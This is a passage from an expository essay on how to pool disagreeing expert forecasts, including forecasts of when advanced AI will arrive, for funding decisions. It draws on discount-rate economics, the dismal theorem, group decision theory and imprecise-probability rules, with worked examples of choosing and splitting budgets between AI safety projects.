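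Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks the reasons to focus on early dates are slightly stronger overall, and suggests acting on the 30% quantile of one's distribution as a rule of thumb. For the linear pool of the three experts, the 30% quantile is 5.2 years and the median is 13.8 years. Delaney accepts that in theory one should weigh an action's effects across all dates.

### The precedent in economics

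Economists who disagreed about discount rates had the same problem. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a future benefit loses value in today's money. At 1% a year, £1 million due in 100 years is worth about £368,000 today, while at 7% it is worth £912.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, drew on the opinions of 2,160 economists about the right rate for projects to limit climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. Weitzman averaged their discount factors, the values today of £1 due in H years, and worked out the single rate R(H) that would give the same result:

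e^(−H × R(H)) = [e^(−H × r₁) + e^(−H × r₂) + … ] / n

The terms have the same form as the three experts' chances of a long wait. The effective discount rate therefore falls over time towards the lowest rate in the sample, just as the linear pool's hazard rate falls towards the lowest of the experts' hazard rates.

With two economists, one at 1% and one at 7%, the £1 million is worth about £184,000 today, the average of its values at the two rates, £368,000 and £912. Discounting at their average rate of 4% gives only £18,300. The first row below shows the effective rate for these two economists. The second shows it for Weitzman's survey, using the gamma curve fitted to the positive answers in *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014).

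| Years ahead | 1 | 30 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two economists, at 1% and 7% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Weitzman's survey, gamma curve | 4.00% | 3.29% | 2.41% | 1.27% |

The method has influenced policy. Britain, France, Norway and Denmark recommend discount rates that decline with the time horizon, and Britain has applied its schedule to a high-speed rail line and to the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations.

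*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) defends the growing influence of the lowest discount rates by arguing that people with high rates have almost no interest in the distant future, so those who do care about it should decide. This argument doesn't apply to forecasts, because experts who expect AI within ten years aren't indifferent to 2150. They think AI will have arrived long before then, and may have good evidence.

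The formula is also as sensitive to one extreme answer as a pooled tail is. If one of the 2,160 economists chose −3%, that answer alone would make £1 due in 400 years worth at least £75 today. The gamma curve avoids this by leaving out rates below zero.

Other critics question what Weitzman chose to average. If we instead average how much £1 invested today will have grown to in 100 years at 1% and at 7%, the effective rate is 6.3%, not 1.7%. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, call this kind of conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. They conclude that it disappears when people plan their spending optimally, and that the long-run rate does decline towards its lowest possible value. But Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, showed that no social preference within the standard framework of discounted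 expected utility generally supports Weitzman's formula. Expected value is linear only for payoffs in a common unit, and a pound in a world with 1% interest isn't worth the same as a pound in a world with 7%.

### Disagreement about facts or about values

Freeman and Groom argue that the right way to combine the economists' answers depends on how they interpreted the survey question. Some may have read it as an ethical question about how much weight future generations deserve. In that case, polling more economists would describe the disagreement more accurately but wouldn't reduce it. Averaging discount factors is then defensible, but another option is a majority vote, which would produce the median rate at every horizon.

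Others may have been forecasting market interest rates. In that case each answer is an estimate of the same number, and the errors partly cancel. If the average answer is r̄, the answers have a standard deviation of σ, and the panel contains as much information as N independent experts, the effective rate is

R(H) = r̄ − σ²H / (2N)

With an average of 4%, a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points and N = 12, the rate for 400 years ahead is about 3%, compared with 1.27% from averaging discount factors. With N = 1,000, the rate rises to 3.99%. Freeman and Groom found that the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon emissions was three times as large under Weitzman's method as under this method with N = 12.

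Because the date of advanced AI is a matter of fact, their argument seems to count against the linear pool's long tail, unless the experts hold rival models and only one is right. The case for averaging quantiles fails under the same condition. A survey of thousands of researchers who have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues may also provide only as much information as a dozen independent opinions. The economists' precedent therefore supports acting on the linear pool only if one already thinks the experts' models are rivals.

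### When the expected loss has no limit

Expected value cannot guide a decision if the tail is so heavy that the expected value is infinite. Weitzman (2009) proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this can happen, and called the result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman asks how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption about two centuries from now. An extra unit matters more to someone poorer. Under a standard formula, its value is c^(−η), where c is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth of today's level.

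Let y be the logarithm of c, so that the extra unit is worth e^(−ηy), and suppose y follows a bell curve. If we know the curve's standard deviation, the average of e^(−ηy) is finite, because the probability of a collapse shrinks faster than the value of the extra unit grows. But we have to estimate the standard deviation from limited evidence, and averaging over its possible values gives a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The value of the extra unit still grows exponentially as y falls, so the average is infinite. More data thin the tail, but it remains a power law for any finite number of observations.

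To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption can't fall, and ties it to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of the worst catastrophe. If they value survival at 100 times their yearly consumption, and η is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. The theorem is that the amount worth giving up rises without limit as the value placed on survival does. The analysis therefore depends on a number nobody knows how to measure.

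Nordhaus accepted the warning but disputed its scope. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) concluded that the theorem's conditions are limited and don't hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010) gave a fuller reply with simpler mathematics in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Suppose that at very low consumption, c, the probability density shrinks in proportion to c^k. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite whenever 1 + k is greater than η, which measures risk aversion. A fat tail therefore produces the dismal result only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

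Nordhaus estimated k from declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all declines of more than about 15% and about 2.4 for the very worst. At k = 3, the dismal result holds only if η is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe and higher than the 2 Weitzman used. The weakness of this test is the assumption that a global collapse would follow the pattern of national wars and depressions. Weitzman objected that past data provide little evidence about events outside past experience.

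The standard formula for the value of consumption makes zero consumption infinitely bad. This has the odd consequence that a society following the formula would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus would instead treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing we can do would prevent the worst outcomes, they are the same under every option and shouldn't affect the choice. A funder comparing two grants needs to know only how each grant would change the future.

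The tail that Weitzman used in the climate example also came from pooling. Weitzman averaged the 95% quantiles of 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and got 7°C. This is quantile averaging at one probability level. One study's 95% quantile was infinite, and Weitzman replaced it with 8.2°C because it would have made the average infinite. Nordhaus objects that if the studies used even partly independent data, their combined evidence should give a narrower range than the typical study. Suppose one study estimates a mean from 10 observations and another from 10,000. The average of their upper limits is 0.36, but the upper limit from all the data together is 0.02.

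### How far out the decision depends on the tail

Nordhaus suggests a test that a funder can apply to any pooled forecast. A government deciding how far buildings must stand from a geological fault, for example, could first consider only earthquakes expected at least once a century, then add those expected once in a thousand years, and so on. If the recommended distance barely changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes for a while and then settles, the tail has what Nordhaus calls weak dominance. If it never settles, the tail has strong dominance and no best policy exists.

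The linear pool of the three waiting-time experts can produce any of these results, depending on the grant. The table compares three grants: the five-year project, an institution that does one unit of good a year until the event, and a fund that grows by 10% a year (compounded continuously) until the event. Each row counts any wait longer than the cut-off as ending there.

| Longest wait counted | Five-year project | Institution | Fund, as a multiple of its size today |
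|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 71 | 12 | 4.4 |
| 50 years | 71 | 23 | 49 |
| 100 years | 71 | 35 | about 4,800 |
| 300 years | 71 | 60 | over 800 billion |
| No limit | 71 | 75 | infinite |

A funder can safely judge the five-year project on the pooled distribution, even if the tail fits badly. For the institution, about a fifth of the expected value comes from waits longer than 277 years, the 200-year expert's 75% quantile. Beyond that point, the forecast is only the analyst's fitted curve. Before paying for such an institution, a funder should check how much the estimate of 75 changes under other curves.

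The fund's expected value is infinite even though none of the experts has a power-law tail. An exponential tail is enough to make it infinite when the payoff's growth rate exceeds the hazard rate, as it does here for both the 20-year and the 200-year expert. The growth rate is plausible, since Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year.

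Growth at that rate for centuries is far-fetched, so the limit should apply to the payoff. Forethought finds it plausible that the growth could last another 10 to 20 years. With growth limited to 20 years, the three experts expect the fund to reach 1.9, 4.4 and 7.0 times its present size. Their average is 4.4, the same as the linear pool's, and the 200-year expert keeps a third of the weight.

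## The case for keeping the disagreement explicit

One dike expert put the chance of failure at about 5% and the other at about 85%, and the linear pool of their views had a median of 46%. Some analysts think decision makers shouldn't be given that number. The climate scientist David Keith argued in 1996 that experts with incompatible models shouldn't be averaged. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run several expert surveys on climate and energy, took the same position in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). Both would run each expert's view through the whole decision analysis and show the results side by side.

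One of Keith's reasons for keeping the disagreement explicit is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, adds that differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought, which an average would hide.

### One analysis per expert

The forecasts of the three epidemiologists who gave polio a 20%, 60% and 70% chance of eradication by 2030 illustrate the method. Suppose the health ministry must choose one of three plans now. Converting its polio clinics to other uses is worth 100 if polio is gone and nothing if it isn't. Stockpiling vaccine is worth 90 if polio remains and nothing if it is gone. Keeping the clinics flexible is worth 44 either way. The table gives each plan's expected value.

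| Plan | 20% expert | 60% expert | 70% expert | Linear pool (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the clinics | 20 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Stockpile vaccine | 72 | 36 | 27 | 45 |
| Flexible clinics | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

In every column but the last, converting the clinics is either the best plan by a wide margin or the worst. The last column has only 6 points between the best plan and the worst, so the choice looks minor there.

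Keeping the forecasts separate also shows how much it would be worth to find out who is right. A ministry that knew would get 72, 60 or 70, depending on which expert is right, for an average of 67. That is 17 more than it can expect now, so research to settle the question could be worth up to 17. Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating expert surveys as a cheap substitute for research.

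A defender of the linear pool can do the same calculation, because the pool's valuation is the average of the experts' valuations, and an analyst can report both. The dispute is over what to do next, because the ministry still has to pick a plan. Anyone who converts the clinics after reading the table has in effect given the 20% expert less than the decisive weight. People who want to keep the disagreement explicit therefore need either a reason why no single average is adequate or a way to choose without one.

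### When people differ in values too

The strongest formal reason to keep the disagreement explicit comes from groups whose members disagree about both what will happen and what they want. A foundation's trustees might differ on when advanced AI will arrive and on how much weight to give future generations. An obvious procedure is to average their probabilities, average their values, and choose the plan with the highest expected value.

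Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose a plan when everyone prefers another. They proved that the only procedures meeting all these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member rather than pooling them.

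The reason is easiest to see with two people. Let v₁ and v₂ be the weights on their probabilities, w₁ and w₂ the weights on their values, and E₁[u₂] the expected value of a plan under the first person's probabilities and the second person's values. The group's expected value is then

v₁w₁E₁[u₁] + v₂w₂E₂[u₂] + v₁w₂E₁[u₂] + v₂w₁E₂[u₁]

The first two terms are the two people's own valuations. The last two combine one person's beliefs with the other's values, a combination neither person holds. A plan can look slightly good to both people while the mixed terms are strongly negative, so the group rejects it. The mixed terms disappear only if one person has all the weight on both beliefs and values.

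Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result in a framework that infers people's probabilities from their choices. If the group must also adopt one member's preference when everyone else is indifferent, even a dictatorship fails, because the dictator may be indifferent.

If the two people have the same values, the four terms reduce to v₁E₁[u] + v₂E₂[u], which is the linear pool. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a funder who has settled values and consults experts only about dates. But a funder who averages experts' estimates of how valuable a grant is may be averaging their values too.

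### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, think the theorem's conditions are too strong. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, backing out at 0 and losing at −5, and is 85% sure he will win. Each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer to fight.

If we average the two men's beliefs, each has a 50% chance of winning. If we average their values, either result is worth −2, because one man gains 1 and the other loses 5. Not dueling is therefore better by the averages, though both men want to duel. Gilboa and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, because the men agree only as a result of contradictory beliefs, at least one of which must be mistaken.

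This is spurious unanimity, a term from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2015. The paper describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to sweep away the country's traditional way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little extra trade and leave the traditions intact. An international organisation would pay for the bridge, so cost isn't an issue. Mongin holds that the unanimous vote gives the organisation no reason to build it, since the two groups' reasons cancel out.

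Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to respect unanimity only between plans whose possible results everyone considers equally likely. Suppose all the members give some event a 50% chance. One plan delivers a prize if the event happens, and another delivers it if the event doesn't. Every member is indifferent between the two plans, so the group must be as well, which means that it too gives the event a 50% chance. The rest of the proof extends this to all events, and shows that the group's probabilities must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its values a weighted sum of their values. (Further conditions rule out negative weights.)

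Once unanimity has to rest on shared beliefs, the impossibility disappears and the linear pool returns, which considerably weakens the theorem as an argument against combining. Dietrich (2021) gives a different reply in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. If the group must also update on evidence as a single Bayesian would, and its rule is continuous and respects unanimity in a minimal sense, then it has to average values linearly but pool beliefs geometrically. The two replies lead to different pools because only the second requires updating and pooling to give the same result in either order, which is also what separated linear and geometric pooling earlier.

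Mongin gives an example that challenges every side of this debate. Two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, and each sees only their own. An observer asks each for the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who has drawn a black ball says 90%, because the other ball is probably black too. Someone who has drawn a white ball says 10%. If both say 10%, both have drawn white, so the total is certainly even. Yet any average of their answers is 10%, and any set of probabilities built only from those answers contains only 10%. When experts have information they haven't shared, letting them hear each other's answers helps, but keeping their forecasts separate doesn't.

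### Pooling into a set

If no single distribution represents the experts, the group's opinion could be a set of distributions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose the set of all weighted averages of the experts' distributions. If two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 1%, the set includes every probability from 1% to 10%.

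The motivation comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished two kinds of consensus. At the end of an inquiry, people may agree because they have the evidence. At the start, they can honestly agree only on what they already share. Two people who put a probability at 10% and 1% share only the view that it is between 1% and 10%. Moving both to 5.5% would be a compromise that neither has a reason to believe.

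The set also satisfies external Bayesianity and marginalisation while keeping any distribution that all the experts share, and no standard single-distribution pool does all three. When evidence of 4 to 1 moved the experts from 10% and 1% to 30.8% and 3.9%, the linear pool's result depended on whether the analyst pooled before or after updating, because updating changes the weights inside the average. The set contains every choice of weights, so it runs from 3.9% to 30.8% in either order.

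A set that includes averages of the experts' distributions can include opinions that every expert rejects. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a 10% chance, another gives each a 90% chance, and both consider the events independent. An equal-weight average of the two distributions gives each event a 50% chance, but it gives a 41% chance that both happen, not the 25% that independence implies. An analyst can avoid this by keeping only the experts' own distributions. Doing so also follows the rule against averaging experts whose models are incompatible.

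### Choosing with a set

People often treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In an example that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many experiments have found this pattern, although some suggest it is rarer than researchers usually assume.

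This preference for known odds is ambiguity aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) showed that under certain axioms, someone with such preferences acts as if they had a set Π of distributions and judged each option by its worst expected value in the set:

V = the minimum of Eₚ[u] over all p in Π

This is the maxmin rule. If blue's share can be anywhere from zero to two-thirds, the worst chance of winning is one-third for red and zero for blue, but two-thirds for "blue or yellow" and one-third for "red or yellow", so the rule reproduces Ellsberg's choices. It rests mainly on the axiom that if you are indifferent between two options, you like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because each hedges the other.

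The ministry's worst cases are 20 for converting the clinics, 27 for the vaccine and 44 for the flexible clinics. Maxmin therefore picks the flexible clinics, which the linear pool ranks last.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a rule that can fall anywhere between the two. With a weight μᵢ on each expert, it values a plan at

V = μ₁φ(E₁[u]) + μ₂φ(E₂[u]) + μ₃φ(E₃[u])

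Here φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the rule ranks plans as the linear pool does. If φ bends downwards, a low valuation from one expert lowers a plan's score more than an equally high one from another raises it. A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion to disagreement. The table gives the certain payoff the ministry would consider as good as each plan, with the experts weighted equally.

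| Plan | No aversion | α = 0.02 | α = 0.1 | Unlimited aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the clinics | 50 | 45 | 31 | 20 |
| Stockpile vaccine | 45 | 42 | 34 | 27 |
| Flexible clinics | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

The last column is maxmin. The ministry switches to the flexible clinics when α reaches about 0.024, and polio experts can't tell it what α it should use.

Klibanoff and colleagues' first example is a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success. The manager may guess that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but trust that guess less than a known 20% chance in a lottery, and so act more cautiously on it. The rule still needs those guesses as its weights μ, and the linear pool needs the same weights, so anyone who rejects pooling because nobody can say how likely each expert is to be right must also reject this rule.

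A third approach, Levi's rule of E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Converting the clinics is best if polio's chance of eradication is above 47.4%, and the vaccine is best below that, so the ministry may choose either. It may not choose the flexible clinics, because they are never best.

Another rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it under every distribution. It permits all three plans, because each alternative to the flexible clinics does worse than 44 for at least one expert. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast these two rules with maxmin in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) compares more rules, including one that judges each option by its best case.

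Which plans are allowed can depend on whether the set includes averages of the epidemiologists' probabilities. If the flexible clinics were worth 49, they would be the best plan for any probability between about 46% and 49%. No epidemiologist gives a probability in that range, so E-admissibility would allow the plan only if the set included averages. Maxmin gives the same answer either way, because an average is never lower than the lowest number in it.

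### The most extreme expert decides

Under maxmin, one expert can change the decision no matter how many others disagree. Suppose 100 epidemiologists all put the chance of eradication at 70%, so the ministry converts its clinics. If one more epidemiologist says 1%, the plan's worst case falls from 70 to 1, and the ministry builds flexible clinics instead. The linear pool would fall only from 70% to 69.3%.

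The expert whose forecast sets a plan's value would also change from plan to plan, because each plan would get the valuation of whichever expert rates it lowest. For AI safety grants, the expert with the earliest date for AI's arrival would set the value of a project that has to finish before then, and the expert with the latest date would set the value of emergency preparations. The funder would be using contradictory forecasts in the same round of grants.

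An analyst can remedy this by admitting only credible experts, but the decision then depends on which experts the analyst counts as credible. Klibanoff and colleagues similarly object that a maxmin decision maker's set combines information with attitude. If one funder uses a wider set than another, we can't tell whether that funder knows less or is more cautious.

### Too little decided

E-admissibility has the opposite weakness, since it may permit almost any action. Ryan Greenblatt objects to acting only when an action looks good across a range of probabilities, and his objection applies fully to sets that cover every plausible date for AI.

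Supporters of sets reply that some options are incomparable, and that a theory should be able to express this. Incomparability differs from a tie, because a slight improvement to one of two tied plans would settle the choice. Raising the vaccine's payoff from 90 to 95 does not settle the ministry's choice, because two epidemiologists still favour converting the clinics and one still favours the vaccine.

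The ministry must act anyway, so it needs a second rule for the cases that the first leaves open. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set, which should persuade anyone who accepts the set. Where the distributions disagree about which option is better, maxmin settles the choice, and the paper calls that choice subjectively rational. A funder could use the linear pool as the second rule instead. Either way, the funder can tell grantees which decisions every expert supports and which depend on the second rule.

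### Choices that don't fit together

The philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets on a coin of unknown bias to argue against representing beliefs with sets of probabilities. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone who takes both is sure to gain 5. But if the chance of heads could be anything, each bet has a worst expected value of −10, so a maxmin decision maker who considers them one at a time refuses both.

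A funder could make the same mistake by judging two grants in different months, one that pays off if AI arrives early and one that pays off if it arrives late. The funder can avoid it by considering the grants together. Elga at first argued that no rule for deciding with a set of probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but other philosophers found one that does, and he acknowledged this in a correction. The rule they favour has awkward consequences in other problems.

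Another problem is that new evidence can widen the range of forecasts. In a puzzle devised by Roger White, someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads. Before the toss, everyone gives heads a 50% chance. The coin lands with the claim facing up. Anyone sure that the claim is true is now sure that the coin landed heads, and anyone sure that it is false is sure that the coin landed tails. If your set contains every view of the claim, the chance of heads now ranges from 0% to 100%. The same happens if the denial faces up.

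Suppose a bet wins you 15 on heads and loses you 10 on tails. Before the toss, its expected value is 2.5. Afterwards, its worst expected value is −10, whichever face you see. Under maxmin you would accept the bet knowing you will want to cancel it as soon as you look, and you might pay someone not to show you the coin. The usual defence is that a group with different opinions about the claim would end up divided in the same way, without anyone reasoning badly. That explains the spread of opinion but doesn't make the plan any more consistent.

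A set of distributions can also respond too slowly to evidence. The usual method updates each distribution in the set separately. After 50 quiet years, the range for the three waiting-time experts still runs from 5 years to 200, because each expert expects the same further wait as before. Yet the 5-year expert gave such a long quiet period a chance of only 1 in 22,000. One proposed repair is to drop any distribution that gave the evidence a very small chance. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would remove the 5-year expert, but the analyst has to choose the cut-off, and a different one could completely change a maxmin decision. The smooth rule is less prone to this problem, since Bayes' rule can shift its weights μ.

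### Reports, scenarios and separate budgets

The easiest way to keep disagreement visible is to publish the spread of opinion beside the combined forecast, as Adamczewski did by shading the middle half of respondents. A funder can do the same for a grant's value. But the middle half leaves out the minority who produce most of a pooled tail, so if a grant's value depends on very late dates, the funder also needs to show the outlying experts' forecasts.

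Scenario planning replaces the distribution with a few detailed stories about the future and looks for plans that do tolerably well in all of them. This is close to maxmin, with the stories as the set. Morgan raises concerns about this approach in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. A well-known difficulty is that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. A planner who doesn't assign probabilities to the stories also can't tell how much to give up to be safe in the least likely one.

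If the ministry could split its budget, spending 47% on converting clinics and 53% on vaccine would be worth about 47 whatever happened. That is more than the flexible clinics are worth, and only 3 points less than putting everything into the plan that ranks highest under the pooled forecast.

A funder can also divide the budget among the bodies of opinion and spend each share on the best option under that view. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has described a policy of this kind as worldview diversification. It puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, not just the most plausible one, partly because returns diminish as more money goes to one cause. Its worldviews differ mainly over values, such as how much animals or future generations count, and not over when AI will arrive. Dividing the budget avoids the problem in Hylland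 and Zeckhauser's theorem because nobody has to average the worldviews' beliefs or values.

The same method would work for dates. If the ministry let each epidemiologist allocate a third of the budget, two-thirds would go to converting clinics and a third to vaccine. The pooled value would be 48 instead of 50, but the plan would be steadier. If the second epidemiologist lowered their forecast from 60% to 50%, the pooled probability would fall to 46.7%, and a ministry that maximised expected value would move its whole budget from clinics to vaccine. The split would stay the same because that epidemiologist would still prefer clinics.

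Fixed shares also rule out loans that both sides would want. Money set aside for early arrival has to be spent now, while money for late arrival can wait. People who expect AI late could lend to people who expect it soon, at interest, and the borrowers would gladly accept because they think the money will matter most before the debt falls due. Each side expects to gain by its own forecast. Their unanimity is spurious in Mongin's sense, because they want the loan only as long as they disagree about dates. But if they share the same values, the loan also raises expected value under the linear pool, so a funder who accepts the pool still has a reason to allow it.

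## One funding decision under each approach

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two AI safety projects and consults the three waiting-time experts about when advanced AI will arrive. The quick project takes two years and is worth 1, and the slow project takes 15 years and is worth 2.5. Either is worth nothing if advanced AI arrives before it finishes.

Forethought gives detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques as an example of work that matters most if AI arrives soon. Its examples of work that takes many years to produce results include outreach to high school students and backing candidates for junior offices who may later win senior ones.

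The quick project's expected value is the chance of waiting more than two years. The slow project's expected value is 2.5 times the chance of waiting more than 15 years. For the 20-year expert, these values are e^(−2/20) = 0.905 and 2.5 × e^(−15/20) = 1.181.

| Forecast | Quick project | Slow project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year expert | 0.670 | 0.124 | Quick |
| 20-year expert | 0.905 | 1.181 | Slow |
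| 200-year expert | 0.990 | 2.319 | Slow |
| Linear pool | 0.855 | 1.208 | Slow |
| Quantile averaging | 0.974 | 2.047 | Slow |
| Geometric pool | 0.844 | 0.699 | Quick |
| Median pool | 0.905 | 1.181 | Slow |

The geometric pool switches the choice to the quick project, because it gives the slow project a 28% chance of finishing in time, compared with 48% under the linear pool and 82% under quantile averaging. Maxmin, which ranks projects by their worst expected value, also picks the quick project, with 0.670 against 0.124 for the slow one.

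### How much better the slow project has to be

The payoff of 2.5 is probably the least certain number in the example. Few people would have guessed the payoff of Giving What We Can when Ord helped found it in 2009. More than 10,000 people have since joined it in giving part of their income to charity.

With an exponential forecast, the slow project is the better choice if its payoff is more than e^(13/m) times the quick project's, where m is the mean wait and 13 is the number of extra years the slow project needs. The table gives this break-even payoff for each approach.

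| Approach | Payoff at which the slow project becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 200-year expert | 1.07 |
| Quantile averaging | 1.19 |
| Linear pool | 1.77 |
| 20-year expert, median pool | 1.92 |
| Geometric pool | 3.02 |
| 5-year expert, maxmin | 13.5 |

All four pools lead to the same decision if the payoff is below 1.19 or above 3.02. Tammet and colleagues found a similar pattern for yes/no questions. In their example, someone decides whether to send an answer for review, which costs a fixed fraction of the loss from releasing a faulty one. Averaging the probabilities, averaging the log-odds and multiplying the odds all lead to the same decision when review costs half the loss, but not when it costs a fifth. At a fifth, if the two sources have independent evidence, averaging raises the avoidable expense from 0.165 to 0.182 per answer.

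The other assumptions about the projects matter as much as the payoff. If the slow project took 12 years instead of 15, it would be the better choice under all four pools. If the quick project did twice as much good when the event comes between years 2 and 15, as Greenblatt's arguments about leverage might suggest, its value under the linear pool would rise from 0.855 to 1.227. That is slightly more than the slow project's 1.208, so the quick project would become the better choice under that pool.

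### Dividing the budget

A funder can usually pay for some of each project. Suppose each project has diminishing returns, so that its value is multiplied by the square root of its share of the budget. A quarter of the money then buys half of the value. If the quick project has expected value Q, the slow one has L, and the slow one gets a share s, the total is

Q × √(1 − s) + L × √s

This is highest when s = L² / (Q² + L²).

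| Who decides | Slow project's share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 5-year expert | 3% |
| 20-year expert | 63% |
| 200-year expert | 85% |
| Linear pool | 67% |
| Quantile averaging | 82% |
| Geometric pool | 41% |
| Each expert controls a third of the money | 50% |

The last row is the average of the first three, because each expert controls a third of the money regardless of how much they think is at stake. It differs from the linear pool, which gives more influence to experts who think more is at stake. The 5-year expert thinks the whole budget can achieve at most 0.68, since the event will probably come before either project has done much good, while the 200-year expert thinks it can achieve 2.52. The 200-year expert's preference for the slow project therefore counts for more when the funder averages their valuations.

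Under the linear pool, the even split is worth 1.460 and the best split 1.480, so dividing control among the experts lowers the value by only 1.4%. The even split does 15% better than the best split if the 5-year expert is right and 5% worse if the 200-year expert is. A funder who doubts the equal weights could reasonably accept the 1.4% loss.

Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who funds AI safety, uses both methods. A panel of recommenders advises him, each estimating how much good extra money would do at each organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 12 recommenders in three groups, along with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that averages all their estimates with equal influence. The synthetic recommender's allocation was $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total.

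The two methods favoured different organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1.607 million, nearly all from one group and none from the synthetic recommender. FAR AI, another research organisation, got $919,000, including $676,000 from the synthetic recommender. The zero doesn't prove that the average recommender disliked the institute, because the estimates fall as an organisation's funding grows, and one group had already funded the institute generously. The fund designed the process to favour grants that at least one recommender is excited about, and warns that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. The recommenders also disagree about much more than dates.

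### What it is worth to know who is right

A funder who knew which expert was right would pick the quick project if the 5-year expert was right and the slow one otherwise. Depending on the expert, that choice is worth 0.670, 1.181 or 2.319, which average 1.390. The best choice under the linear pool is worth 1.208, so knowing who is right is worth 0.18. If a project's value grew in proportion to its funding, the funder could spend up to 13% of the budget on finding out.

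This is the expected value of perfect information. In symbols, where wᵢ is the weight on expert i and Vᵢ(a) is that expert's valuation of project a, it is

Σ wᵢ × [the highest Vᵢ(a)] − the highest of [Σ wᵢ × Vᵢ(a)]

A funder with only the pooled curve can calculate the second term but not the first, which depends on each expert's valuation. If three other experts each held the linear pool as their own forecast, the pooled curve and the value of each project would be the same, but finding out which expert was right would be worth nothing.

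Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, did this calculation for foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. They compared four culling policies under three models of how far the virus spreads between farms. With equal weights on the models, the best policy had an expected cost of £540.7 million. Knowing the right model in advance would reduce this to £479.5 million, a saving of 11%.

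Some information is worth much more than the rest. The table gives the value to our funder of a definite answer to each question.

| Question | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| Is the 5-year expert right? | 0.18 |
| Is the 200-year expert right? | 0.09 |
| Is the 20-year expert right? | 0 |

Knowing the last answer wouldn't help the funder, who would pick the slow project either way. *Weighing the unknowns*, a study of how to control an invasive plant, similarly concludes that there is no need to study an uncertainty if resolving it wouldn't improve the outcome.

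Dividing the budget also reduces the value of learning which expert is right. With diminishing returns, that knowledge is worth only 0.08, because the funder has already put some money into each project.

### Staged grants and early signs

Shea and colleagues recommend starting with the action that looks best on the weighted average of the models, monitoring the results, and planning to switch actions if the evidence shifts the weights. A funder can do this by paying for the slow project in stages. *Value of information in natural resource management* distinguishes passive management, where learning is a by-product, from active management, where managers choose actions partly for what they will learn. A funder who pays for better measurements of AI progress is managing actively.

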